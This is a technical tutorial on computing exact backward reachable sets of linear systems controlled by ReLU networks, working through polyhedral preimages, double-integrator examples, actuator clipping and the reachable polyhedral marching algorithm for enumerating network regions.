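# Exact backward reachable sets of linear systems controlled by ReLU networks, computed by enumerating polyhedra

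## What does it mean to compute every state that the controller drives into a target?

A backward reachable set contains every state from which a control system arrives in a target region after a given number of time steps. Engineers compute these sets to check a controller before relying on it. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, mention aircraft collision avoidance as an example. The target contains every state in which two aircraft are closer than the minimum separation distance, and the backward reachable set contains the earlier states that lead to the target.

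Such checks are needed more now that the controller is often a neural network. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) points out that standard training gives none of the convergence and safety guarantees that engineers can usually derive for classical controllers, so someone has to verify the finished system. Most verification methods work forwards, computing where the system can go from a set of initial states. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) observes that backward analysis has had far less attention, partly because the known techniques scale poorly. Most existing backward methods compute only approximations. For linear systems with a common type of network, though, the backward set has flat sides and a finite description, and a computer can in principle compute it exactly.

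### The plant, the network and its regions

The system under control is the plant. Its state x is a list of n numbers, such as positions and velocities, and time advances in discrete steps. A linear plant follows the rule

x⁺ = Ax + Bu,

where x⁺ is the state one step later, u is the control input, and A and B are fixed matrices. The controller is a function π that reads the state and returns the input, u = π(x). Plant and controller together form the closed loop, x⁺ = Ax + Bπ(x). Nothing is left to choose once π is fixed: each state has exactly one successor, and the whole future follows from the present state.

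Here π is a feedforward neural network with rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to the result z. The last layer does the same but without the ReLU.

A neuron is on if its z is positive and off otherwise. An input's activation pattern lists which hidden neurons are on and which are off. Vincent and Schwager (2022) show in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* that for a fixed pattern, the entire network is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant), π(x) = Cx + d, where the matrix C and vector d depend on the pattern. Every z in the first layer is affine in x, and each neuron outputs its z if it is on and zero if it is off. The second layer therefore also receives affine functions of x, and so does every later layer, up to the output.

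The same argument gives the set of inputs that share the pattern. Each neuron contributes one linear inequality, z ≥ 0 if it is on and z ≤ 0 if it is off. Since z is affine in x, each inequality cuts the input space along a flat boundary. Together, the inequalities can be written as Hx ≤ h, with one row per neuron. A set of this form is a polyhedron. It is always convex (the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it), but it can be unbounded or empty. The polyhedron for an activation pattern is called a region of the network. Neighbouring regions share a boundary where some z equals zero. The neuron outputs zero there whether it counts as on or off, so the affine functions of the two regions agree on the boundary and the network is continuous.

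A network with N hidden neurons has at most 2ᴺ activation patterns, so it has finitely many regions. Many patterns correspond to no input. The network is therefore piecewise affine, meaning that it is affine on each polyhedron of a finite subdivision. The closed loop is also piecewise affine, because on a region where π(x) = Cx + d it becomes x⁺ = (A + BC)x + Bd.

As a small example, suppose the state x is a single number, the plant is x⁺ = x + u, and the network π(x) = 2·max(0, −x) − 1 has one hidden neuron. For x ≥ 0 the neuron is off, the control input is −1, and the closed loop is x⁺ = x − 1. For x < 0 the neuron is on, the control input is −2x − 1, and the closed loop is x⁺ = −x − 1. The two regions are half-lines, the closed loop is affine on each, and the formula x⁺ = |x| − 1 covers both.

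### Stepping backwards

The preimage of a set Y under a function f is the set of all inputs x for which f(x) lies in Y. It exists even when f has no inverse, as is usually the case for neural networks. Rober and colleagues name two obstacles to sending a set backwards through a network: a ReLU output of zero could have come from any input z ≤ 0, and the weight matrices may be singular, so that different inputs give the same output. These obstacles make the preimage large, sometimes infinitely large, but it is still well defined.

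Write T for the target set. The t-step backward set Pₜ contains all states from which the closed loop is in T after exactly t steps. Zhang and colleagues compute it by the recursion

P₀ = T, Pₜ = preimage of Pₜ₋₁ under the closed loop.

A state reaches T in t steps exactly when its next state reaches T in t − 1 steps, so repeating a one-step calculation finds every such state.

In the small example, take T = [−0.25, 0.5]. A state enters T after one step if |x| − 1 lies between −0.25 and 0.5, which gives

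P₁ = [−1.5, −0.75] ∪ [0.75, 1.5].

Applying the same calculation to both intervals of P₁ gives

P₂ = [−2.5, −1.75] ∪ [−0.25, 0.25] ∪ [1.75, 2.5].

Pₜ is the set of states that are in the target after exactly t steps. For example, the state 0 lies in the target, moves to −1, which is outside, and then returns to 0. It therefore belongs to P₀, P₂ and P₄ but not to P₁ or P₃. The set of states that visit the target at some point within t steps is the union of P₀ through Pₜ.

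Zhang and colleagues also confine the state to a fixed set X. Rober and colleagues explain that this is useful because the target alone doesn't show which earlier states are realistic. For example, a vehicle at an enormous speed could reach the target from very far away, but the engineer may know that it never travels that fast. However, a recursion that intersects with X at every step drops any trajectory that leaves X and comes back, so X has to be large enough to contain every trajectory that matters.

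Papers in this field use the term "backward reachable set" differently. Vincent and Schwager use it for the preimage under a network. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) reserves it for the states from which some admissible control input would lead to the target, and uses "backprojection set" for the states that the network sends there in exactly t steps. The set based on admissible inputs requires no knowledge of the controller, which is useful if the controller is a black box or does not exist yet, but Rober and colleagues describe it as a very conservative over-approximation of what a particular network does. The t-step backward set defined above is always defined for a particular network.

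### A finite union of polyhedra

Exact computation relies on the fact that if the target is a polyhedron, or a finite union of polyhedra, then every Pₜ is also a finite union of polyhedra. The proof is by induction on t. Suppose Pₜ₋₁ is such a union. The preimage of a union is the union of the preimages, so each polyhedron can be handled separately. Within one region the closed loop is affine, and the states that an affine function sends into a polyhedron are those that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. Adding the region's own inequalities to that list gives one polyhedron, possibly empty. Pₜ is the union of these polyhedra over all pairs of a region and a polyhedron in Pₜ₋₁, and there are finitely many such pairs.

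In the example, P₁ consists of two intervals and the closed loop has two regions, so P₂ can have at most four pieces, and it has exactly four. P₂ appears above as three intervals because two of the pieces, [−0.25, 0] and [0, 0.25], meet at zero. The number of pieces can grow quickly with the size of the network and the number of steps, and this growth causes most of the practical difficulty.

Each piece is convex, but the union can have almost any flat-sided shape. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) gives several small examples for networks without a plant. In one, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons was trained to imitate the parabola x²/20 on samples from −20 to 20. The preimage of the output interval [100, 105] is two separate intervals, [−80.88, −77.35] and [68.46, 71.48]. The true parabola takes those values on [−45.83, −44.72] and [44.72,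 45.83], so the network's preimage has the right number of branches, but they are in the wrong places and are not symmetric. Sampling near the training data could not have revealed this, because no training example had an output near 100. Forets and Schilling also computed the preimage of all outputs at or below zero and found it empty, which proves that the network never produces a negative number.

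Unbounded sets arise just as easily. For the affine function −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ + 2, the preimage of the interval [2, 3] is an infinite band across the plane. Forets and Schilling then take the preimage of this band under the ReLU, applied to each coordinate. The result is the union of the part of the band with x₁ > 0, a half-infinite horizontal strip to its left, and the entire quadrant in which both coordinates are zero or negative. The quadrant is included because the ReLU maps all of it to the origin, which lies in the band. The union is connected and unbounded but not convex.

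In a closed loop, a bounded target can have an unbounded one-step preimage only if A + BC is singular on some unbounded region, because an invertible matrix maps only a bounded set of states into a bounded target.

### An unsafe target and a goal

If T is a set of unsafe states, Pₜ contains exactly the states that reach T at step t. Let X₀ be the set of states in which the system may start. If X₀ does not overlap T or any of P₁, P₂, … up to the chosen horizon, no trajectory from X₀ enters T within that horizon. If X₀ does overlap one of these sets, every state in the overlap is a genuine counterexample because the sets are exact, and an engineer can simulate the failure from that state.

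If T is a goal, the same computation yields exactly the states from which the system is in T at step t, and success for all of X₀ depends on whether these sets cover it. Akinwande and colleagues state the condition as a single step t at which the backward set contains all of X₀. This is sufficient but not necessary. In the example, the system reaches the target from state 1 after one step and from state 2 after two, but no single step works for both, because it is in the target only at odd steps when it starts from 1 and only at even steps when it starts from 2. For a system without disturbances, it is enough that the union of the backward sets covers X₀.

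An exact set works for both unsafe targets and goals because it contains every state that the closed loop takes into the target, and no others. An outer approximation contains the exact set and possibly other states, so it can lead to false alarms about an unsafe target and cannot be used to certify that a state reaches a goal. An inner approximation lies inside the exact set, so it can be used to certify success but can omit states that lead to harm.

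In the example, the smallest single interval that contains P₂ is [−2.5, 2.5], which includes the state −0.5. This is a bad false alarm, because the closed loop maps −0.5 to itself and a system that starts there never enters the target.

Convex outer approximations cause similar problems in forward analysis. Rober and colleagues describe a robot that passes above or below an obstacle depending on where it starts. A single convex set containing all possible future positions must also include the space between the two routes, where the obstacle is, so a forward method that uses such a set cannot certify that the robot is safe, even though it is. Backward analysis can, because the obstacle's backward sets do not intersect the starting set. This example favors backward over forward analysis when both use convex sets. It is a weaker argument against exact forward analysis, which could represent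 the two routes as separate pieces.

One set can answer both questions only because each state has a single successor. Akinwande and colleagues allow a disturbance, which can give a state many possible successors, so they need two definitions. The right set for a goal contains the states from which every possible trajectory lands in the target, while the right set for an unsafe region contains those from which at least one does.

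### Where the idea came from

Backward recursions are much older than neural network controllers. Kerrigan, Lygeros and Maciejowski (2002), in *A Geometric Approach to Reachability Computations for Constrained Discrete-Time Systems*, trace theirs to Witsenhausen's 1968 suggestion to use dynamic programming and to papers by several other authors between 1969 and 1971. Their problem was harder in one respect, because they wanted the states from which some controller could reach the target despite disturbances. With a fixed controller and no disturbance, their predecessor operation reduces to the preimage, apart from any constraints on states and inputs. They worked with piecewise affine systems and noted that, if the target is a single bounded polyhedron, the set one step back is a union of polyhedra but need not be convex or connected.

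The underlying mathematics dates from the early 1980s. *Nonlinear regulation* (Sontag, 1981) proposed discrete-time systems that are affine on each part of a finite polyhedral partition as an approach to nonlinear control. *Remarks on Piecewise-Linear Algebra* (Sontag, 1982) states that images and preimages of polyhedra under such maps are finite unions of polyhedra, and that composing two such maps gives another. These results cover any number of time steps, because t steps of the closed loop are one map composed with itself t times. Sontag did not require the maps to be continuous.

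For neural networks, the credit goes to Maire (1999), in *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra*. Maire wanted to restate what a trained network computes as explicit rules, and treated this as an inversion problem, solved by sending unions of polyhedra backwards through the network. Networks then mostly used smooth sigmoid functions, which the method replaced with piecewise affine approximations, so its results were generally approximate. Forets and Schilling, who drew attention to this work again, add that the early methods assumed bounded inputs, bounded activations or activation functions that take every real value, and that these assumptions exclude the ReLU. They closed this gap, which they call small. They also remark that recent authors on backward reachability for neural network controllers seem not to have known of the earlier work.

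## How is one time step inverted exactly?

The proof that every backward set is a finite union of polyhedra also gives a way to compute one, region by region. The list of regions must come from a separate method, such as the marching algorithm of Vincent and Schwager, which moves from each region to its neighbours. The remaining computation is matrix multiplication and linear programming.

### The formula for one region

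Number the regions R₁, R₂ and so on, and write the inequalities that define Rₖ as Eₖx ≤ eₖ. Write the controller on Rₖ as π(x) = Kₖx + gₖ, where K is the usual letter in control engineering for a matrix that turns states into inputs. The next state is then

y = (A + BKₖ)x + Bgₖ.

Let the target be the polyhedron of all y with Hy ≤ h. The next state lies in it exactly when H(A + BKₖ)x + HBgₖ ≤ h. Moving the constant to the right and keeping only the states in Rₖ gives the piece that this region contributes:

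Rₖ ∩ {x : H(A + BKₖ)x ≤ h − HBgₖ}.

Every step of the derivation is an equivalence, so the piece contains exactly the states of Rₖ that enter the target. Its description has one row for each inequality of the region and one for each inequality of the target, though some rows may be redundant. If the plant has a known constant term c, so that x⁺ = Ax + Bu + c, the right-hand side of the target rows becomes h − HBgₖ − Hc. If the analysis confines the state to a polyhedron X, the description also includes the inequalities of X.

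### A worked example with one neuron

Consider a mass on a line with position p and velocity v. The input u is its acceleration, constant over a time step of length one:

p⁺ = p + v + 0.5u, v⁺ = v + u.

This plant is the double integrator, a standard test case. Let the controller be u = −ReLU(p + v). The sum p + v is the position the mass would reach after one step with no input, so the controller applies a negative input when that position is positive and otherwise does nothing. The target is the square |p| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1.

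The single neuron divides the plane along the line p + v = 0. Below the line the neuron is off, u is zero, and the closed loop is p⁺ = p + v, v⁺ = v. The target inequalities become |p + v| ≤ 1 and |v| ≤ 1. Together with the region's own inequality, p + v ≤ 0, they give the first piece:

−1 ≤ p + v ≤ 0, |v| ≤ 1.

It is a parallelogram with vertices (−2, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, −1), where the first coordinate is p.

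Above the line the neuron is on and u = −(p + v), so K = (−1, −1) and g = 0. The matrix A + BK has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 0), which means that p⁺ = 0.5(p + v) and v⁺ = −p. The target inequalities become |p + v| ≤ 2 and |p| ≤ 1, and with p + v ≥ 0 they give the second piece:

0 ≤ p + v ≤ 2, |p| ≤ 1.

This is a parallelogram with vertices (1, −1), (1, 1), (−1, 3) and (−1, 1).

On the line p + v = 0, the first piece requires |v| ≤ 1 and the second requires |p| ≤ 1. These conditions are the same there because p = −v, so the pieces share the whole edge from (1, −1) to (−1, 1). Their union is a connected six-sided figure.

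The union is not convex. The state (−2, 1) belongs to the first piece and (−1, 3) to the second, but their midpoint (−1.5, 2) belongs to neither. At the midpoint the neuron is on, and the next state is (0.25, 1.5), whose velocity is too high for the target. The figure has an inward corner at (−1, 1).

Areas give a quick check on the result. The pieces have areas 2 and 4, and the closed loop multiplies area by 1 on the first and by 0.5 on the second (the determinants of the two matrices), so each image has area 2. Together they add up to 4, the area of the target. The first piece maps exactly onto the left half of the square and the second onto the right half. The smallest upright rectangle around the union, [−2, 1] × [−1, 3], has area 12, twice that of the exact set.

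### Why singular matrices do no harm

The formula multiplies H by A + BKₖ and doesn't invert any matrix, so it applies even when A + BKₖ has no inverse.

A small change to the controller makes the point. With u = −ReLU(p + 1.5v), the closed loop where the neuron is on becomes

p⁺ = 0.25(2p + v), v⁺ = −0.5(2p + v).

Both coordinates depend only on 2p + v, so the matrix is singular and the entire region collapses onto a line. The target inequalities become |2p + v| ≤ 4 and |2p + v| ≤ 2, of which only the second matters. The piece is

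−2 ≤ 2p + v ≤ 2, p + 1.5v ≥ 0,

a strip that starts at the region's boundary and runs off to infinity. Moving along the strip leaves 2p + v unchanged, and so leaves the next state unchanged too. A singular matrix always works this way: it removes constraints in some directions, and the piece extends in those directions as far as the region does. If A + BKₖ is zero, every state in the region has the same successor, and the piece is either the entire region or empty.

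The inverse of C matters in forward computation, because describing the image of a polyhedron under y = Cx + d by inequalities in y requires eliminating x. If C is invertible, substituting x = C⁻¹(y − d) eliminates it. If not, Vincent and Schwager use projection methods such as Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes one variable at a time by combining inequalities. Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, warn that such elimination methods typically have doubly exponential complexity. For polyhedra described by inequalities, a single affine step is therefore easier to compute backwards than forwards.

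Inverting one time step takes only a few matrix products and a small linear program per region, but it is difficult for large networks because they have so many regions. Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, call the exact one-step set "computationally intractable". Akinwande and colleagues still described sending sets backwards through a network as a known challenge in 2026.

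### Boundaries that belong to two regions

The usual definition counts a neuron as off when its input z is exactly zero, so each boundary belongs to only one of the two neighbouring regions, and the other region has a strict inequality, z > 0. Vincent and Schwager replace this with z ≥ 0 because linear programming works with non-strict inequalities. The change is safe because the affine functions of neighbouring regions agree on their shared boundary.

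The drawback is that some states appear in two pieces, like those on the shared edge in the example. This adds no wrong states and no area, but it can produce flat pieces with no interior. If the target in the example is 0 ≤ p ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1, the region where the neuron is off contributes only the edge from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), which the other piece already contains.

An exact method can discard a flat piece as a duplicate only after checking that another piece contains it. Discarding all flat pieces can lose states. Take the earlier closed loop x⁺ = |x| − 1, now with the target [−2, −1]. Only the state 0 reaches this target in one step. The regions x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 each contribute the single point {0}, so a program that drops all flat pieces would report an empty backward set.

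### Finding the empty pieces

Many regions contribute nothing because none of their states enter the target. A linear program with a zero objective can detect these regions by searching for an x that satisfies both Eₖx ≤ eₖ and H(A + BKₖ)x ≤ h − HBgₖ. If the solver finds one, the piece is non-empty, and x is a state that enters the target in one step. If no such x exists, some non-negative multiples of the inequalities add up to a contradiction.

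Suppose the target in the example shrinks to 0.5 ≤ p ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1. Where the neuron is off, p + v ≤ 0. The next position there is p + v, so reaching the target requires p + v ≥ 0.5. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 0.5, so this piece is empty. Where the neuron is on, the piece is 1 ≤ p + v ≤ 2, |p| ≤ 1.

The same program can also check safety. If the starting set X₀ is a polyhedron, we can add its inequalities to the program, and any solution is then an initial state from which the system enters the unsafe target at the next step. If the program has no solution in any region, no such state exists. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) applies this kind of test to networks without a plant. It checks a property by solving linear programs inside each region, and the network violates the property if at least one region does.

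### A target made of several polyhedra

If the target is a union of polyhedra, the formula applies to each one separately. Only H and h change, while Kₖ, gₖ and the region's inequalities stay the same. Vincent and Schwager therefore process several targets in one pass through the regions, and each additional target requires one more preimage and one more intersection per region.

This is what makes a second step backwards possible, because the set to be inverted is then the union found in the first step. In the example, two regions and two target polyhedra give four combinations:

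| Neuron now | Next state lies in | Inequalities | Vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | first piece | p + v ≤ 0, −1 ≤ p + 2v ≤ 0, −1 ≤ v ≤ 1 | (1, −1), (0, 0), (−2, 1), (−3, 1) |
| off | second piece | −1 ≤ p + v ≤ 0, 0 ≤ p + 2v ≤ 2 | (0, 0), (−2, 2), (−4, 3), (−2, 1) |
| on | first piece | p + v ≥ 0, −2 ≤ v − p ≤ 0, −1 ≤ p ≤ 1 | (0, 0), (1, −1), (1, 1) |
| on | second piece | 0 ≤ p + v ≤ 2, 0 ≤ v − p ≤ 4 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 3), (−2, 2) |

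All four are nonempty and meet at the origin, which the closed loop maps to itself. From the far corner (−4, 3), the mass reaches the target in two steps. It first coasts to (−1, 3) with the neuron off. The neuron then switches on and applies u = −2, which brings the mass to (1, 1), a corner of the target.

If the polyhedra of a target overlap, the pieces may overlap too. This does not change which states are in the union, but it wastes computation.

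### Control limits as extra neurons

Real actuators have limits. If the network asks for more than the largest input u_max or less than the smallest input u_min, the plant receives the limit instead. This clipping, or saturation, is itself piecewise affine, and Zhang and colleagues write it with two ReLUs:

clip(u) = ReLU(−ReLU(u_max − u) + u_max − u_min) + u_min.

If u is above u_max, the inner ReLU is zero and the result is u_max. If u is between the limits, both ReLUs are active and the constants cancel, leaving u. If u is below u_min, the outer ReLU is zero, leaving u_min.

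The clipped controller is also a ReLU network, with two more layers and two more neurons per control input. The old output layer now computes u_max − u. The next layer multiplies by −1 and adds u_max − u_min, and the last layer adds u_min. With a single control input and u_min less than u_max, the two new neurons cannot both be off in the same region. Each region of the original network therefore splits into at most three, where the control is unclipped, at its upper limit, or at its lower limit.

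The extra neurons make the description of the computed set larger. Zhang and colleagues computed five steps for a double integrator with one input and a controller with 15 hidden neurons. They store the set as a hybrid zonotope, a compact description that here needs one two-valued variable per neuron and step. They report 85 such variables, which is 5 × (15 + 2). For a robot with two inputs and another 15-neuron network, they report 95, or 5 × (15 + 4).

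Clipping can both remove states from a backward set and add them. Limit the input in the worked example to −1 ≤ u ≤ 1. Since u is never positive there, only the lower limit matters, and it takes effect where p + v ≥ 1. On that new region K = 0 and g = −1, so the next state is (p + v − 0.5, v − 1). The original second piece is replaced by two pieces:

0 ≤ p + v ≤ 1, |p| ≤ 1

and

1 ≤ p + v ≤ 1.5, 0 ≤ v ≤ 2.

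They share the edge from (1, 0) to (−1, 2). The state (1, 1) is no longer in the set, because the weaker push now takes it to (1.5, 0) instead of (1, −1). The state (1.2, 0.1) is now in the set, because it moves to (0.8, −0.9), while the unlimited controller would have pushed it to a velocity of −1.2. An analysis that ignores the limits can therefore be wrong whether the target is a goal or an unsafe set.

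An earlier paper, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, used the same construction with the signs arranged differently. It replaces each ReLU with linear bounds, so the two added neurons could make its sets looser. In an exact computation, they add regions but do not reduce accuracy.

### Do marching methods work only for networks in isolation?

Zhang and colleagues motivate their method partly by a limitation of Vincent and Schwager's marching method. They write that marching is "only applicable to NNs in isolation, not neural feedback systems". Rober and colleagues had claimed more narrowly in 2022 that marching handles a network that models the dynamics but does not directly apply to a network controller with known dynamics.

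The marching algorithm runs on the controller network alone and returns every region Rₖ, along with the Kₖ and gₖ that define the control u = Kₖx + gₖ there. Substituting this control into the plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu gives the exact closed loop on Rₖ, x⁺ = (A + BKₖ)x + Bgₖ. The plant adds no regions because it is affine everywhere. The one-step backward reachable set is the union, over all regions, of the states in Rₖ that this map sends into the target. This union becomes the target for the next step backward.

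The other route is to turn the whole closed loop into one ReLU network and march through that. The obstacle is the term Ax, which bypasses the controller's hidden layers. Since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), extra neurons can carry the state through each layer unchanged, and the output layer can combine it with the control input. Entesari and Fazlyab do exactly this, for forward analysis, because the bounding tools they wanted to use accept only networks without bypasses. In the worked example the position becomes

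p⁺ = ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p) + ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v) − 0.5·ReLU(p + v),

and the velocity has a similar expression. The network now has five neurons instead of one. The carrying neurons also switch at p = 0 and v = 0, which cuts the plane into six regions where two would do, and the backward set comes out as six pieces with the same union. In n dimensions these artificial cuts can multiply the number of regions by up to 2ⁿ. A shift avoids them: if every coordinate stays above −c on the states of interest, x = ReLU(x + c) − c holds there with all the carrying neurons on. Applying A and B region by region is simpler still.

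Published computations also count against the objection. Vincent and Schwager's 2021 conference paper, which introduced marching, already covers a network applied repeatedly, as in a robot's feedback loop. Applying a network T times is the same as applying one network with T copies of its layers, and they used this to compute a 50-step backward set for a network trained to imitate a damped pendulum. In an earlier version of their letter, Zhang and colleagues ran marching on a similar pendulum network for 50 steps and got the same exact sets as with their own method. Marching took 69.8 seconds and their method took 0.9, although marching lists the polyhedra and a hybrid zonotope leaves them implicit. The pendulum has no separate controller, so it supports the narrower claim as well as the reply. In a later example that does include a controller, Vincent and Schwager combined it with a camera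 model and learned aircraft dynamics into a single ReLU network and marched through the closed loop.

The objection is thus right about what the 2021 paper demonstrated, but the method can do more. Including a known linear plant only requires multiplying the algorithm's output by A and B. This also weakens Zhang and colleagues' claim that theirs is, to their knowledge, the first result that can compute the exact backward set for a linear model with a network controller. The older theory of piecewise affine systems covers that case once the controller's regions are listed. Their letter adds a closed-form expression for the set, and the size of this expression grows only linearly with the number of neurons and steps.

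## How does reachable polyhedral marching find every region?

The formula for one time step requires a list of the network's regions. Testing all 2ᴺ activation patterns would produce this list, but most of those patterns don't occur for any input. Vincent and Schwager give the example of a random network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons each, which has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 conceivable patterns but only 166 regions.

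Reachable polyhedral marching starts in one region, works out which regions border it, moves on to those, and stops when it finds no new ones. Moving to a neighbour is delicate because the program has to work out the neighbour's activation pattern without knowing any input that lies there. Vincent and Schwager added a formal proof of correctness for their 2021 algorithm in the 2025 journal version.

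### From a starting point to a region

A small example shows every step. The plant is again the double integrator with position p and velocity v, and the controller now has two hidden layers. The first layer has three neurons,

z₁ = p, z₂ = p + 1, z₃ = v,

and the second has one,

z₄ = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) + ReLU(z₃) − 1.

The control input is u = −ReLU(z₄). Four digits describe a pattern, with 1 for each neuron that is on and 0 for each that is off.

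The walk can start at any point that is not on a region's boundary. At p = 1 and v = −1, the network computes z₁ = 1, z₂ = 2, z₃ = −1 and z₄ = 1 + 2 + 0 − 1 = 2, so the pattern is 1101.

Next, the program turns each neuron into an inequality in p and v. This is immediate for the first layer. For a later neuron, the program multiplies out the weight matrices of the earlier layers, with a zero in place of every neuron that is off. In the example, z₄ = p + (p + 1) + 0 − 1 = 2p. The four inequalities are therefore

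p ≥ 0, p ≥ −1, v ≤ 0, 2p ≥ 0.

Continuing the multiplication through the output layer gives the control law on this region, u = −2p.

### Which inequalities matter

Two of the four inequalities can be removed without changing the region. The program first scales each inequality so that its coefficient vector has length one. This turns 2p ≥ 0 into a second copy of p ≥ 0, which the program deletes. Vincent and Schwager stress that duplicates must be deleted before testing for other redundant inequalities. Each copy makes the other redundant, so a program that tested every inequality against all the others at once would delete both and lose a side of the region.

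The program then checks whether each remaining inequality is redundant by solving a linear program. It leaves the inequality out and finds how far the others let a point move in the direction that inequality limits. To test p ≥ −1, for example, it maximizes −p subject to p ≥ 0 and v ≤ 0. The maximum is 0, and p ≥ −1 allows −p to be as large as 1, so the other two inequalities already imply it. The region is the quadrant p ≥ 0, v ≤ 0.

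A network with hundreds of neurons would need hundreds of these linear programs for every region. Vincent and Schwager therefore first compute the smallest axis-aligned box around the region, which takes two linear programs per coordinate. An inequality that holds strictly everywhere in the box cannot form a side of the region, so they discard it. Checking this takes only arithmetic, because the signs of the coefficients determine the corner of the box where the inequality comes closest to failing. They found that this shortcut can remove up to 90% of the redundant inequalities. Another common heuristic, ray shooting, did not help in their tests.

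Each inequality that remains after the redundant ones are removed corresponds to a facet, a flat side of the region with one dimension less than the state space, and a neighbouring region lies on the other side of each facet. The boundary of a redundant inequality touches the region at a corner or edge at most, so it provides no facet to cross.

### Why flipping one neuron is not enough

The starting region has two facets, on the lines p = 0 and v = 0. The line p = 0 is the boundary of neuron 1, but flipping only that neuron does not give the region on the other side. The flip produces the pattern 0101. With neuron 1 off, z₄ becomes 0 + (p + 1) + 0 − 1 = p, so the pattern requires p ≤ 0 for neuron 1 to be off and p ≥ 0 for neuron 4 to be on. The pattern therefore holds only on the half-line p = 0, v ≤ 0, which is the facet itself.

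Neuron 4 has to flip as well. Its input is 2p to the right of the line and p to the left, so it changes sign at p = 0 together with z₁. The correct neighbour, with pattern 0100, is the half-strip −1 ≤ p ≤ 0, v ≤ 0, where the control input is zero.

Further up the same line, where v > 0, only neuron 1 flips. There z₄ equals 2p + v on the right and p + v on the left. Both are positive near the line, so neuron 4 stays on. The program therefore can't assume that neurons 1 and 4 always flip together, and has to check at each facet.

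A program that flips only neuron 1 and discards the flat result as empty never crosses the lower half of the line. In this example, it would still reach the half-strip through the regions with positive velocity. If the analysis covers only states with v ≤ 0, that route is unavailable, and the program would report only one of the three regions.

### The neighbour theorem

Vincent and Schwager's theorem gives the correct rule for any facet. Let R be the current region, R′ its neighbour, and a·x ≤ b the inequality that holds in R and defines their shared facet.

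- If a neuron's input z is not zero on the entire facet, the neuron has the same state in R′ as in R.
- If z is zero on the entire facet, then in R′ it is a multiple of a·x − b. The neuron is on in R′ if the multiple is positive, and off if it is negative or zero.

The second case includes neurons whose z is zero throughout R. They count as off there but may switch on across the facet.

Suppose z is nonzero somewhere on the facet. Then z is positive or negative at some interior point of the facet. Because z is a continuous function of x, it keeps that sign at nearby points in R′. A neuron's state is constant inside a region, so this sign determines the neuron's state throughout R′.

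Now suppose z is zero on the entire facet. By continuity, the affine formula for z in R′ is also zero there. In n dimensions, an affine function that is zero on a facet of dimension n − 1 must be a constant multiple of a·x − b. Vincent and Schwager show this by choosing enough independent points on the facet to determine the function up to a constant factor. Since a·x − b is positive inside R′, the sign of that factor determines the neuron's state there.

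The program has to update the neurons layer by layer, because the formula for z in R′ depends on which earlier neurons are on in R′. A neuron whose boundary coincides with the facet does not always flip. For example, if the second-layer neuron's input were 2·ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 1, it would equal p just to the right of the line p = 0 and −p just to the left. The input would be zero on the line and positive on both sides, so the neuron would stay on.

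Some recent papers use the simpler rule. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) write in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* that adjacent regions differ in exactly one digit of the pattern. *Discrete Functional Geometry of ReLU Networks via ReLU Transition Graphs* (2025) treats sharing a facet as equivalent to differing in one neuron. The regions 1101 and 0100 are a counterexample to both claims, since they share a facet but differ in two neurons.

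The simpler rule is still correct for almost all weights. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) relies on assumptions that exclude coinciding boundaries and that hold with probability one if the weights are random. In the example, changing the constant in z₄ from −1 to −1.1 separates the boundaries of neurons 1 and 4 and creates a thin region between them.

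In networks with special structure, though, different neurons often share a boundary. If only one first-layer neuron is on in some region of a network without biases, every second-layer neuron that receives its output has the same boundary. The same happens if a network carries the state past the controller with pairs such as ReLU(p) and ReLU(−p), because both neurons switch at p = 0, and so do their successors in every later layer. Marching through a closed loop written this way therefore requires the full theorem.

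### Completing the walk

The program keeps a list of the patterns it has visited and a list of those still waiting. It takes a waiting pattern, computes the region's essential inequalities and affine function, crosses every facet, and adds any neighbour that is on neither list. If it handles the patterns in order of arrival, the example produces this table from top to bottom:

| Pattern | Essential inequalities | Control input u | Neighbours |
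|---|---|---|---|
| 1101 | p ≥ 0, v ≤ 0 | −2p | 0100, 1111 |
| 0100 | −1 ≤ p ≤ 0, v ≤ 0 | 0 | 1101, 0000, 0110 |
| 1111 | p ≥ 0, v ≥ 0 | −2p − v | 1101, 0111 |
| 0000 | p ≤ −1, v ≤ 0 | 0 | 0100, 0010 |
| 0110 | p ≥ −1, v ≥ 0, p + v ≤ 0 | 0 | 0100, 0010, 0111 |
| 0111 | −1 ≤ p ≤ 0, p + v ≥ 0 | −p − v | 1111, 0110, 0011 |
| 0010 | p ≤ −1, 0 ≤ v ≤ 1 | 0 | 0000, 0110, 0011 |
| 0011 | p ≤ −1, v ≥ 1 | 1 − v | 0111, 0010 |

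Eight of the 16 possible patterns occur. Of the ten shared facets, only the one between 1101 and 0100 needs two flips. A shorter list could describe the controller, because the four regions with u = 0 together form a single polyhedron, defined by p ≤ 0, v ≤ 1 and p + v ≤ 0. The walk lists them separately because their patterns differ.

The walk must end, because there are finitely many patterns and each joins the waiting list at most once. Vincent and Schwager argue that it finds every region because neighbours connect all the regions. For any region, we can draw a straight line from the starting point to a point inside it. Apart from the interiors of facets, the boundaries have at most n − 2 dimensions, so we can shift the end point slightly to make the line miss those parts. The line then passes from region to region through the interiors of facets, and since the walk crosses every facet,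 it reaches the chosen region.

The argument still works if the state is confined to a polyhedron X, because X is convex, so it contains the whole line. If the states of interest form several separate polyhedra, each one needs its own starting point.

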